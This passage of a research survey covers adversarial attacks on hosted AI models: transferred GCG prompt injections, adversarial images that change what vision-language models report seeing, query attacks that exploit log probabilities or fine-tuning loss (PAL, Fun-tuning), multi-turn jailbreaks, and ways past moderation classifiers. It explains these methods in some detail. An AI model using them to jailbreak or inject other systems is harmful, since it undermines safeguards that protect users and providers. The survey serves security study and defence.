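In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) measured this kind of transfer by using GCG to compute injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and then trying them unchanged on seven other models. They placed the injections in emails, files and other material that simulated agents read while doing ordinary tasks. Some injections were tailored to a single task, while others were meant to work across many.

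An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action. A program checked this by inspecting the simulated accounts and files, which avoids the problem of unreliable judges. The table gives the average success rate per run, so repeated attempts don't inflate the rate.

| Target | Injections for a single task | Injections for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
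| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% | Under 2% |

The injections transferred fairly well within the Qwen family, even to a model nearly 60 times larger than the surrogate. They almost never transferred outside the family, though Gemini was again a partial exception. Injections meant for many tasks did worse on the surrogate but usually better on other models, which fits the idea that narrowly optimised attacks overfit.

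The test favoured the attacker in one respect, because the researchers chose 20 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal for which GCG had already found injections that worked on Qwen3-4B. The low rates on GPT-5 and Claude therefore can't be explained by injections that never worked on any model.

However, a 4-billion-parameter model is a weak stand-in for GPT-5, and GCG performed poorly in this setting. On two of the four groups of tasks, Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with a version that picked replacement tokens at random instead of using the gradient. The random version succeeded on about 33% of runs against Qwen3-4B, and normal GCG on about 25%. If the gradient didn't help even on the model it came from, this experiment is weak evidence of how well a better gradient attack would transfer.

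A query attack that used GPT-5's responses to improve readable injections succeeded against the model in only 4.7% of runs, but it worked at least once in four attempts on 30% of task combinations.

An attack may transfer better between two hosted models from the same provider. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tests injections planted in an agent's long-term memory. The researchers optimised injections against GPT-5-mini and used them unchanged on GPT-5. Success fell only from 80% to 70% when the agent's memory worked by retrieving stored text. With Mem0, another memory system, it fell from 85% to 0%. The paper suggests Mem0 requires more precisely formatted injections, which the attacker would have to adapt to each model.

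The surrogate was also a hosted model, so the researchers had no access to its weights or gradients. They didn't repeat the full optimisation on GPT-5 because it would have cost too much. An attacker might prefer to practise on the cheaper model for the same reason, but doing so leaves a record with the target's provider, unlike practice on a downloaded model.

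## Measured transfer to hosted image and vision-language models

Adversarial images have transferred to recent hosted models more reliably than gibberish suffixes. In tests published in 2026, images altered using open models made GPT-6 Astra describe a different picture, chosen by the attacker, 60% of the time. These attacks only change what a model reports seeing. Researchers have found it much harder to make an image that gets a model it wasn't optimized on to comply with a request the model would normally refuse.

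### Why images are a different case

Gradients apply directly to pixels, as explained earlier, so an attacker can spread a faint, precisely calculated change over a whole image.

However, a hosted service may shrink or compress an image before the model processes it, which can remove faint changes. Suppose an attacker brightens two pixels in a two-by-two block by 8 levels and darkens the other two by 8. If the service halves the image's width and height by averaging each block, the changes cancel out. Patterns that cover larger areas survive better. Success rates measured on a hosted service already include any such losses, while rates measured on a downloaded model may not.

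Transfer rates also depend on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the answer the attacker chose. With 1,000 possible labels, 999 count as success for an untargeted attack and only one for a targeted attack. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of adversarial images transfer between classifiers, depending on the models, the data and other factors. The choice of goal alone can shift the transfer rate across nearly that whole range.

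### The attack on Clarifai

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) used 100 photographs and five public classifiers to compare untargeted attacks, which are meant to cause any wrong label, with targeted attacks, which are meant to cause a chosen one. Images from untargeted attacks computed on one classifier fooled the others 61% to 95% of the time. Images from targeted attacks always produced the chosen label on the classifier they were computed on, but only 0% to 4% of the time on the others.

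The researchers then computed images on four of the classifiers at once and tested them on the fifth. With this surrogate ensemble, targeted success rose to between 11% and 46%, depending on which classifier they held out, and untargeted success rose to between 94% and 100%. The targeted images were also changed more than before, but larger changes hadn't helped with a single surrogate.

They also sent images to Clarifai, a company that sold image labelling through an API. They didn't know Clarifai's model or training data, its set of labels differed from theirs, and they didn't use its answers to train a surrogate. The table shows the results for targeted images, 100 from each source.

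| Source of the images | Labels unrelated to the photograph | Labels close to the attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|
| One surrogate | 57% | 2% |
| Ensemble of four | 76% | 18% |

The same 100 ensemble images therefore succeeded 76% of the time by the untargeted standard and 18% by the targeted one. The researchers judged by eye whether a label was close to the target. In one case the target was "sea lion", and Clarifai labelled an altered photograph of a pug "sea seal" and "ocean". Most of the images made for an untargeted attack also fooled Clarifai, but the paper gives no exact rate.

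### Four commercial vision platforms

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), Mao, Fu and colleagues ran a much larger test on Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud. They tried 180 combinations of surrogate settings and attack algorithms, varying the surrogate's architecture, depth and training. They applied each combination to the same 200 photographs, producing 36,000 adversarial images per task.

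Commercial platforms return several labels with confidence scores, and their labels rarely match a researcher's list exactly. Mao and colleagues therefore compiled a list of acceptable labels for each class and ignored low-confidence labels. They counted an untargeted success when no acceptable label for the original object remained, and a targeted success when the platform returned the label that the surrogate gave the altered image. The targeted test is looser than Liu and colleagues' because for most of the algorithms the attacker hadn't chosen that label in advance.

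The first two columns of rates are averages over attacks from the ResNet family of surrogates. The last column is for random changes made without gradients.

| Platform | Untargeted, average | Targeted, average | Untargeted, random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

The researchers warn against ranking the platforms by these figures, which depend on ten object classes and hand-made label lists. The untargeted rates also include any photographs that a platform would have mislabelled without an attack.

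An attacker who chose the surrogate model and attack algorithm well could do much better than average. With surrogates from another family, VGG, the paper's regression estimates for the best surrogate and algorithm add up to an untargeted success rate of about 45% on Google and 29% on AWS.

The random changes beat the average gradient attack on all four platforms. The researchers moved every value in an image up or down at random by a tenth of the brightness range, and repeated this until a version fooled the surrogate or they had made 1,000 attempts. The comparison favours the random changes, since many of the gradient attacks altered the images less overall. Still, some untargeted successes may come from degrading the image, so an untargeted rate means little without a comparison with random noise of the same size. Noise is a poor explanation for targeted successes, because when Liu and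 colleagues added random noise to their photographs, none of their five classifiers gave the chosen label.

Several of Mao and colleagues' findings contradicted results from laboratory models:

- Simpler surrogates weren't reliably better. Among the VGG surrogates, a network with 16 layers beat both shallower and deeper ones. For ResNet, depth made no clear difference in recognising objects. Demontis and colleagues had found that simpler surrogates transfer better, but they measured complexity by how much the loss varies, not by the number of layers, so the two results can both be right.
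- No family of surrogates was best overall, whereas an earlier laboratory study had found that VGG models made much the best surrogates.
- Attacks that made the surrogate more confident in its wrong answer, as measured by its raw scores, often transferred no better. The gap between the surrogate's probabilities for its top two labels was a better guide.

The surrogate's training also affected targeted and untargeted attacks differently. Surrogates pretrained on a large image collection were about 5% more accurate than those trained from scratch. Using them raised the average targeted success rate by 2.0 percentage points but lowered the untargeted rate by 1.8 points. A single measure of similarity between surrogate and target therefore can't predict both kinds of transfer.

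One laboratory result did hold up on hosted models, where the single-step fast gradient sign method again transferred better than PGD, with an untargeted success rate about 7 points higher. Attacks that fit the surrogate more closely can transfer worse, as the overfitted text suffixes did.

### Changing what a vision-language model sees

A vision-language model answers questions about images. Its image encoder turns an image into lists of numbers called embeddings, which a connector passes to a language model. Many open models use a version of CLIP, a public encoder trained to match images with their captions.

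An attacker can therefore ignore the language model and attack only an encoder. The usual method, which grew out of *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), starts with a source image x and a target image whose content the attacker wants the model to report. The attacker looks for a small change δ that makes the two embeddings similar:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \cos\left(f(x+\delta),\, f(x_{\text{target}})\right) \quad \text{with } |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every pixel } i$$

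Here f is the surrogate encoder. The attack is targeted because the hosted model must describe the target image, not just get the source image wrong.

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version called M-Attack, which uses three CLIP encoders as surrogates. It matches a different random crop of the image at each step, which favours changes that carry recognisable content over those that look like uniform noise. The researchers altered 100 images and sent them to hosted models. The table shows results for three limits on how much each pixel could change, out of 255 brightness levels. The last two columns use a stricter test that compares the model's description with keywords the researchers had written for the target image.

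| Hosted model | Limit of 4 | Limit of 8 | Limit of 16 | Limit of 16, over half the keywords | Limit of 16, all keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 82% | 95% | 54% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11% | 46% | 78% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 5% | 29% | 18% | 3% |

The paper's headline 95% success rate on GPT-4o comes from a lenient test. The hosted model captioned both the altered image and the target image, and the attack counted as a success if an automated similarity score for the two captions was above 0.3. Only 13% of the descriptions contained every keyword for the target image. If the target shows a child eating cake, a description of a child in a park would get the main subject right but miss most of the scene.

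Chance matches probably add little to these rates. *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models* (2024) measured a baseline of 0% on four commercial systems. In that paper, the proposed attack worked on all four, but when Li and colleagues ran it on newer models, it succeeded on only 0% to 2% of images.

Other papers use different tests of success. *AnyAttack* (2024) asked the hosted model how relevant a text was to the altered image, and counted "partially relevant" as a success. *Transferable Visual Adversarial Attacks for Proprietary Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2025 workshop paper by Hu, Yu and colleagues, reports targeted captioning rates of up to 84.8% on GPT-4o and 47.1% on Claude 3.5, with a limit of 8 levels. The GPT-4o rate is close to Li and colleagues' 82% at the same limit, but the Claude rate is far above their 5%,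 perhaps because the attack was better or the test easier. For text recognition, the attack's success rates were only 31% and 24%, even with a limit of 16. Changing a picture's general subject may be easier than changing details such as the words in it.

The results for the newest models come from Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. They found that M-Attack's gradients for two overlapping crops of the same image were nearly perpendicular. The encoders cut an image into fixed square patches, so shifting the crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch and therefore the gradient. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from many crops at each step, which keeps what they share and cancels much of what is specific to each crop. The attack also adds images similar to the target and a more varied set of surrogates.

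| Hosted model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% |

These rates don't show the general decline seen with text suffixes. The original M-Attack succeeded less often on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-4o (40% against 95%), but much more often on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (85% against 29%). The two papers may have used different settings, so the size of these changes is uncertain, but newer models clearly aren't all more resistant. Success against one provider's models also doesn't reliably predict success against another's.

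### Making a model comply with a refused request

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They studied more than 40 open-weight models and optimised images to make the models give harmful answers to many different requests. Every image worked on the model it was optimised on but had little or no effect on other models. Optimising images on eight models at once didn't improve transfer.

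The exceptions involved near-copies. In one test, the target started from the same weights as the surrogate but was trained on some additional data. Another model scored the replies for harmfulness and usefulness. The image raised the target's score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the surrogate. Ensembles of eight very similar models could bring the target's score close to the maximum, but they failed on a model whose connector, unlike the others', was trained separately at the start.

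The captioning attacks and the failed jailbreaks have different goals, which can explain most of the apparent conflict between their results. A captioning attack only has to make the encoder's output resemble that of another ordinary picture. The language model then describes that picture as usual, so the attack doesn't have to overcome a refusal. An image jailbreak has to change how the language model responds to a harmful request. Schaeffer and colleagues' images did this by exploiting the encoder, the connector and the language model together, so a difference in any of them could make the attack fail.

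*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tested the same family of open models with text. Its GCG suffixes transferred between some of the models, especially those built on related language models, so these models weren't immune to transferred jailbreaks. The paper's explanation is that text is a vision-language model's natural input, while an image acts more like a direct disturbance of its internal activations, which differ from model to model. This fits the failed image jailbreaks, but it can't be true of all image attacks, since the captioning attacks also use images and did transfer. They may transfer because they imitate the embedding of a real picture, which every vision-language model has learned to interpret.

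Schaeffer and colleagues left open the possibility of transferable image jailbreaks. They suggested that their search had too much freedom, since there are vastly more possible images than 20-token suffixes, and that a more constrained search might do better.

Cui, Li and colleagues have since reported some success with such a search in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026). On average, an image computed on a single open model worked on other models much more often than earlier gradient-based image jailbreaks did. The tests included three hosted models: GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. All three are small, older models, so the results are weak evidence about the providers' strongest ones.

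### Whether a shared encoder explains the successes

If a hosted model used a public version of CLIP as its encoder, an attacker could download the part of the model that matters most for a captioning attack, and the attack would be close to white-box. Providers rarely disclose their encoders, so outsiders have only indirect evidence of which ones they use.

Li and colleagues' results are evidence against the hosted models containing an exact copy of any of the three CLIP encoders they used. They also ran the older embedding attack on each encoder separately, and it succeeded on at most 2% of images on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attack should have worked much better on a model that contained one of the encoders unchanged. This isn't conclusive, because the encoders are so sensitive to small shifts that a service's resizing could have spoiled the attack.

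M-Attack also depended heavily on using several encoders. Its success fell by about 40% without the ensemble, which suggests that the attack exploits features many encoders share. Li and colleagues similarly argue that models trained on different data still learn to pick out the main objects in a picture. The Clarifai attack is consistent with this explanation, because some of its targeted images transferred years before CLIP existed.

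The weakness seems to lie in the visual part of the hosted models. M-Attack succeeded 35% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning and 37% without it. Li and colleagues suggest the rates are close because the two versions have similar vision components.

For jailbreaks, a shared encoder isn't enough. Schaeffer and colleagues' images failed to transfer even between models with the same encoder.

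## What the answers of an API give an attacker

Attackers who can query a hosted model can run a query attack instead of relying on transfer. They use each response to decide what to change next, and the number of queries they need depends mostly on how much information each response contains.

### Scores from an image classifier

An attacker who sees a classifier's score for the class they want can calculate the loss for any image they send. Two queries are then enough to estimate one entry of the gradient. The attacker raises one value in the image slightly for the first query, lowers it by the same amount for the second, and compares the losses:

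$$\text{slope}_i \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here x is the image, L is the loss, h is the size of the change, and eᵢ is an image that is 1 at value i and 0 everywhere else. If the loss is 4.6003 after raising a value by 0.001 and 4.5997 after lowering it by 0.001, the slope is 0.0006 / 0.002, or 0.3.

Repeating this for the whole image takes many queries. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, because each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue. At two queries per value, a full gradient takes 536,406 queries. PGD needs a new gradient at every step, so an attack of 100 steps would take more than 50 million.

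Ilyas and colleagues avoided most of this cost by changing all the values at once. They generated a pattern of random noise, added it to the image for one query and subtracted it for the next. The difference between the two scores shows how steeply the loss rises in that random direction. They then combined the results for several patterns:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2\sigma k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left[L(x + \sigma u_j) - L(x - \sigma u_j)\right] u_j$$

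Each u is a noise pattern, k is the number of patterns and σ sets the strength of the noise. Patterns that change the loss a lot get more weight in the sum, and those that lower it are subtracted. The attacker then runs PGD with this estimate in place of the true gradient.

Each estimate of the gradient is very poor. It used 50 noisy copies of the image, made from 25 noise patterns, which in so many dimensions typically gives a cosine of about 0.01 with the true gradient. But the errors differ from step to step and largely cancel out, while the small correct part adds up. The attack took a median of 11,550 queries, or about 230 steps. That is about 2% of the queries needed to measure one full gradient value by value.

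Many services return scores for only a few top classes. If an attacker wants a service to label a photograph of skiers as "dog" and "dog" isn't one of those classes, small changes to the photograph usually won't put it there, so the attacker gets no score for "dog" and can't estimate a slope. Ilyas and colleagues solved this by starting from a photograph of a dog. They moved it gradually towards the photograph of the skiers, adjusting it at each step to keep "dog" among the returned classes.

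In 2018 they used this method on Google Cloud Vision, an image-labelling service. It was a harder target than the "Google" model that Papernot and colleagues had attacked, because Google had trained it on its own large collection of images. The researchers didn't know the full set of labels, and the service returned up to ten of them with confidence scores that weren't probabilities. The final image still looked like skiers to a person, but the service's top label was "dog", with a score of 91%. It still recognised much of the scene, since its other labels included "snow" and "winter".

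The paper shows one successful image and doesn't report how many queries it took. The median of 49,624 queries for attacks that used only the top score comes from tests on the researchers' own classifier. The attack on Google's service changed pixels by up to 10% of the brightness range, twice the limit in the local tests. It proved that a query attack could work on a large commercial service, but the paper doesn't give a success rate or a cost for it.

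### Labels alone

Without scores, an attacker can still search for the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. Suppose the classifier labels one image "cat" and another "dog". The attacker blends the two images equally, asks for the blend's label, and repeats the process between the blend and whichever original has the other label. Each query halves the remaining range, so ten queries locate a boundary point to within about 1/1,000 of the distance between the original images.

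A label is much more informative near the boundary, because a tiny change to the image can flip it. The attacker can add small random changes, note which ones keep the label they want, and average those to estimate which direction leads further into the wanted class. They then move along the boundary towards the original image and repeat until the difference between the two images is hard to see.

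Ilyas and colleagues used a related idea to replace the missing score. They made 50 copies of an image, added different random noise to each, and measured the fraction that the classifier gave the label they wanted. If 40 copies got that label, the image scored 0.8. An image well inside the wanted class keeps its label more often than one near the boundary, so this fraction rises and falls much as a real score would.

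Each of these scores takes 50 queries instead of one, which accounts for nearly all of the roughly 54-fold increase in queries when the attacker sees only the label instead of the top score. An attacker who plans to alter many images may do better to use the queries to train a surrogate on the labels, as Papernot and colleagues did.

Boundary search can't be applied directly to language models, because there is no halfway point between two sentences. Attacks on text therefore depend more on the API returning a score.

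### Log probabilities

At each step, GCG shortlists token swaps and then tests them. Only the shortlisting requires a gradient, so if an API reveals enough about its log probabilities, an attacker can shortlist swaps on a surrogate model and use the hosted model's responses to choose among them.

Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, built an attack on this division of labour, with the open model Vicuna-7B as the surrogate. Each step goes as follows:

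1. The attacker uses the surrogate's gradient to generate a batch of token swaps, as in GCG.
2. The attacker runs the surrogate on the batch and keeps the quarter with the lowest loss.
3. The attacker sends these to the hosted model and calculates their loss from its log probabilities.
4. The swap with the lowest loss on the hosted model becomes the new suffix.
5. The attacker can also fine-tune the surrogate on the hosted model's replies, so that the two models behave more alike on similar suffixes.

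The third step was difficult because OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for only the five most likely next tokens, which often didn't include the one the attacker wanted. But the API let customers raise any token's raw score, so the researchers sent some queries twice, once normally and once with a boost for the wanted token. If a boost of 10 leaves the wanted token's log probability 2 below the top token's, it was 12 below without the boost. Subtracting 12 from the top token's log probability in the normal query then gives the wanted token's.

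Scoring a candidate this way takes two queries for each token of the target opening. With a typical opening of 18 tokens and 32 candidates per step, a budget of 25,000 queries would last only 21 steps. PAL saves queries by dropping a candidate as soon as it fails to produce a token of the opening that other candidates produce.

The researchers tested PAL on 50 harmful requests, allowing up to 25,000 queries for each. They compared it with TAP, an earlier attack in which one language model rewrites the prompt and another judges the target's replies. They also tried a version of PAL that had no surrogate and chose token swaps at random. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced a harmful reply. A dash means they didn't run the test.

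| Attack | Needs from the target | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Text replies | 4 | 80 | 58 |
| Random swaps, no surrogate | Log probabilities | 26 | – | – |
| PAL, surrogate unchanged | Log probabilities | 48 | 78 | 70 |
| PAL, surrogate fine-tuned | Log probabilities | 42 | 84 | 74 |

PAL's best-known result is its 84% success rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo. The abstract compares both this and PAL's 48% on Llama-2-7B with "4% for the current state of the art", but the 4% is TAP's result on Llama-2-7B only. On the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo where PAL reached 84%, TAP reached 80%, a difference of two requests out of 50.

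Even this small difference may overstate PAL's advantage. Sitawarin and colleagues checked the replies from every step of their own attack, PAL, and counted a success if any was clearly harmful. But they took TAP's result for that version of GPT-3.5-Turbo from the original TAP paper, which had checked only the highest-rated reply to each request. When they ran TAP themselves on the newer version and applied the same rule to both attacks, PAL led by 16 points.

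Log probabilities therefore helped much more on Llama-2-7B, which resisted attacks better, than on GPT-3.5-Turbo. They also changed the cost of an attack. On the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, TAP averaged 23 queries per successful attack and PAL about 2,800. But TAP also has to run two other language models, so at early-2024 prices it cost $1.34 per success, compared with $0.40 for PAL.

The surrogate is useful here mainly as a filter. In a test on Llama-2-13B without fine-tuning, the surrogate's loss levelled off or rose while the target's fell, so the best suffixes for one model weren't the best for the other. Yet using the surrogate raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B from 26% to 48%. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that the two losses match on most random suffixes but not on the few best ones. A surrogate can therefore help rule out bad candidates even if suffixes computed entirely on it wouldn't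 transfer to the target.

A test with access to the model's weights suggests that much of GCG's strength comes from the exact loss rather than the gradient. Researchers improved GCG in several ways and ran it on Llama-2-7B for 1,000 steps. The improved attack made the model begin its answer with the target opening for 94% of requests when it used gradients to choose swaps, and for 78% when it chose them at random. The original GCG reached 56% with gradients.

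### Forcing an exact reply

Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, divided the work between surrogate and target in a similar way, but with the harder goal of making the target output a given harmful string word for word. Their attack tries thousands of random one-token changes on the surrogate, without using its gradients, then sends the most promising 32 to the target.

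The paper compares transfer with this kind of query attack. GCG suffixes computed on Vicuna-13B and sent unchanged to Vicuna-7B never produced the exact string. Using the target's responses to select the changes, with the same surrogate, raised the success rate to 38.8%. With a surrogate identical to the target, the rate was 79.1%.

An attack on a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo designed to complete text used Mistral 7B, an open model without safety training, as the surrogate. Mistral 7B would be a poor choice for a pure transfer attack because it has no trained refusals to overcome. But this attack only needs the surrogate to help predict which changes make a string more likely, which Mistral 7B can do.

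The attack produced 79.6% of 574 harmful strings for at most 10 cents each, and 86.0% for at most 20 cents each. However, 28% of the strings needed no optimisation, because the researchers' specially designed starting prompt already produced them. When the attack started from random text instead, it produced only 2 of the 20 strings tested. The 86.0% success rate therefore depended on both a good starting prompt and feedback from the target.

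The API's answers were also slightly random. When Hayase and colleagues sent one prompt 1,000 times, its loss varied with a standard deviation of 0.068. That noise would hide the 0.0006 difference in the pixel example above, but replacing a token usually has a much larger effect. The losses of the best and worst prompts the attack was keeping at any time typically differed by at least 3, so small random errors in the scores would do little to stop it. However, about 10% of the finished prompts failed when the researchers sent them again.

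### Which APIs return log probabilities

Both attacks depended on features that providers can remove, and OpenAI has since restricted those features. The two papers and *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025), a study of Google's fine-tuning interface, describe the following changes.

| Date | Log probabilities available to customers |
|---|---|
| Before about September 2023 | OpenAI returned them for text in the customer's prompt, so one query could score a whole target string |
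| Early 2024 | OpenAI returned the top five for each new token, and customers could bring other tokens into the list; Cohere's text-generation API returned all of them; Anthropic returned none |
| March 2024 | OpenAI stopped customers' boosts from affecting which tokens appeared in the list |
| 2025 | OpenAI returned the top 20; Cohere and GooseAI returned all of them; some other providers returned none |

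The March 2024 change made the two-query calculation obsolete on OpenAI's API. According to Hayase and colleagues, an attacker could still recover the log probabilities through repeated queries as of May 2024, but this would make the attack much more expensive.

Hayase and colleagues don't say why OpenAI made the change. Concern about model theft is one plausible reason, since researchers had already shown that queries could reveal part of a production model's weights.

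A service can also return log probabilities that are of little use for an attack. Google's business platform, Vertex AI, gave an average log probability for the replies a model wrote. If the model refused a request, the attacker could learn how likely that refusal was, but not how likely the model was to write the reply the attacker wanted.

These policies vary by provider, by model and sometimes between two interfaces to the same model. An attack that used log probabilities in 2024 may not work on the same company's current API, so the provider's current documentation is a better guide to what the API returns than the paper that reported the attack.

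### Training loss from a fine-tuning interface

A provider that hides log probabilities may still reveal much the same information through its fine-tuning service. These services often report the training loss so that customers can see whether training is working. The loss measures how unlikely the model found the outputs in the customer's examples, which is close to what an attacker wants to know.

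Labunets and colleagues used the loss reported by Google's fine-tuning API to improve prompt injections against Gemini models. They submitted candidate injections as training examples, each paired with the reply they wanted. Because they kept the training too slight to change the model much, the loss indicated how likely the original model was to give that reply. Their aim was to find injections that would work on the original model, which other people use to read emails, web pages and code.

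The leaked training loss was an imperfect guide for an attacker because it included an unknown amount that depended on the input, and the service reported the losses in shuffled order. The researchers recovered the order with only 7% to 8% of positions wrong. For long replies, the training loss matched the model's log probabilities almost perfectly. For short replies it was noisier, but the candidate with the lowest training loss was still usually one of the best.

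They tested the attack on 40 handwritten injections from a public benchmark, adding optimised text before and after each one. An injection counted as a success only if the model followed it without warning the user. As a control, they ran the same search with random numbers in place of the training loss.

| Target | Original injections | Search with random feedback | Search with training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
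| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

The control is important because the researchers kept the best version of each injection found during the search. Keeping the best of many random versions raised the success rate by 16 to 19 percentage points. Using the leaked loss added about 21 more points, slightly more than half of the total gain.

The attack was cheap but slow. Each injection required 90 fine-tuning jobs, which took about 15 hours for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google didn't charge for fine-tuning at the time, and all the other queries together cost less than $10. The attack did badly at some tasks, succeeding only about 10% to 20% of the time when the injection was meant to send users to a fake password-reset page.

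The results seem to contradict Google's own report on Gemini 1.5, but Google attempted a much harder task. It looked for injections that worked across many cases, while Labunets and colleagues optimised each one for a single case. According to their description of Google's report, an automated search with internal access and 15 million queries produced injections that succeeded at most 9% of the time.

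Injections also transferred between Gemini versions. Those computed on 1.0 Pro succeeded 87% to 89% of the time on other releases of 1.0 Pro. On 1.5 Flash, they succeeded 49% to 56% of the time, compared with 26% to 30% for the original injections. Injections computed on 1.5 Flash succeeded more than 72% of the time on 1.0 Pro and more than 60% on 1.5 Pro.

Success rates were also above 80% on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, but injections found with random feedback did about equally well. This shows that 2.0 Flash was easy to inject, but it doesn't show that the leaked loss helped. The researchers suggest that the model may have been better at following instructions, including injected ones.

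Labunets and colleagues told Google about the problem in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google restricted the interface so that customers could no longer run training that left the model almost unchanged or match reported losses to individual examples, both of which the attack relied on. The restrictions also take some control away from ordinary developers, who use the same options and loss reports to train their models well. Labunets and colleagues argue that similar attacks might work on other providers' fine-tuning interfaces, but they tested only Google's.

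### Text replies

An attacker who sees only text gets no score, but can create one by using another model to rate the replies, as TAP does. A reply can also show why an attempt failed, for example because the model recognised the request as harmful or misunderstood it. This information is harder to turn into a gradient than a log probability is, but a person or a language model can use it to write a better prompt.

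*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared attacks with and without this kind of adaptation on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Both researchers work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The study used 30,090 single-turn prompts, each of which got one reply with no follow-up. It also used 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could continue the conversation, for instance by rewording a refused request, splitting it into parts or escalating gradually.

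Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% in single-turn tests and from 7.89% to 88.30% in multi-turn tests. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest single-turn rate, but its multi-turn rate was 11.16%. The rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. A model's refusal rate on single prompts was therefore a poor predictor of how often attacks succeeded in longer conversations.

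The increases can't all be due to feedback, because the two tests used different attacks. A multi-turn attack also gives the model more context and the attacker more chances. Attacks on all three Amazon Nova models succeeded less often in the multi-turn tests, with the success rate on Nova Lite falling by 34.74 percentage points. Letting an attacker continue a conversation can't by itself lower the success rate, since the attacker could stop after the first reply. The fall must come from differences in the attacks or in how Cisco counted successes, which could also have inflated the increases on other models.

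The study also makes a better-controlled comparison, between the versions of Grok 4.1 Fast that xAI offers with and without reasoning. In the same multi-turn evaluation, the attack success rate was 88.30% without reasoning and 44.83 points lower with it. An attacker's chances can thus depend heavily on a setting that the customer or the company running an application chooses.

Conley and Chang tested base models, not finished products with their own instructions and filters, so the success rates may be lower in practice. Chang told Help Net Security (*Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*) that such safeguards reduce the risk without eliminating it, but the study didn't measure by how much. An earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models also found multi-turn success rates two to ten times as high as single-turn rates, so models seem to be vulnerable to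 multi-turn attacks whether or not their weights are published.

### Scores and flags from safeguard classifiers

Safeguard classifiers can also give attackers feedback. In early 2024, OpenAI offered a free moderation service that returned a score for each category of harmful content. Using only those scores, Hayase and colleagues computed a single suffix that got 99.2% of 554 new harmful strings past the service. Computing the suffix took 2,000 requests of 32 texts each, or 64,000 scored texts. About a third of the harmful strings in the full collection had passed without any suffix, so the gain was roughly 65 percentage points.

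A classifier that returns only a flag gives an attacker much less information per query. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported an automated attack on production safeguard classifiers. The attack relied only on whether each request triggered a flag. It needed 660,000 to 800,000 queries and ran on accounts exempt from banning.

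## What a hosted service adds around the model

In a white-box experiment, researchers give an input to a model and read the reply. A hosted service has other systems before and after the model, and these can alter the input, block it or help the provider identify who sent it.

Suppose an attacker computes a suffix on an open model, attaches it to a request, and sends the request to a company's hosted model. The table lists the stages this request passes through, from the attacker's account to the provider's logs, and shows how each stage would affect a query attack on the same service. Not every provider uses every stage, and the order can vary.

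| Stage | What a white-box experiment usually assumes | Effect on a transferred input | Effect on a query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and rate limit | The attacker can run the model as often as they like | Almost none, since one request may be enough | Slows the attack and raises its cost |
| Preprocessing | The model receives exactly what the attacker computed | Can ruin it | Weaker, because the attacker adapts to it |
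| Hidden system prompt | The attacker knows everything the model reads | Can weaken it | Weaker, because the attacker adapts to it |
| Input classifier | Only the model has to be fooled | Can block it | Can block attempts, but each block is also feedback |
| The model | The gradients come from the model under attack | Fails if the two models differ too much | Can still work, since the feedback comes from the target |
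| Output classifier | If the model complies, the attacker gets the answer | Can block the answer | Can block answers, but each block is also feedback |
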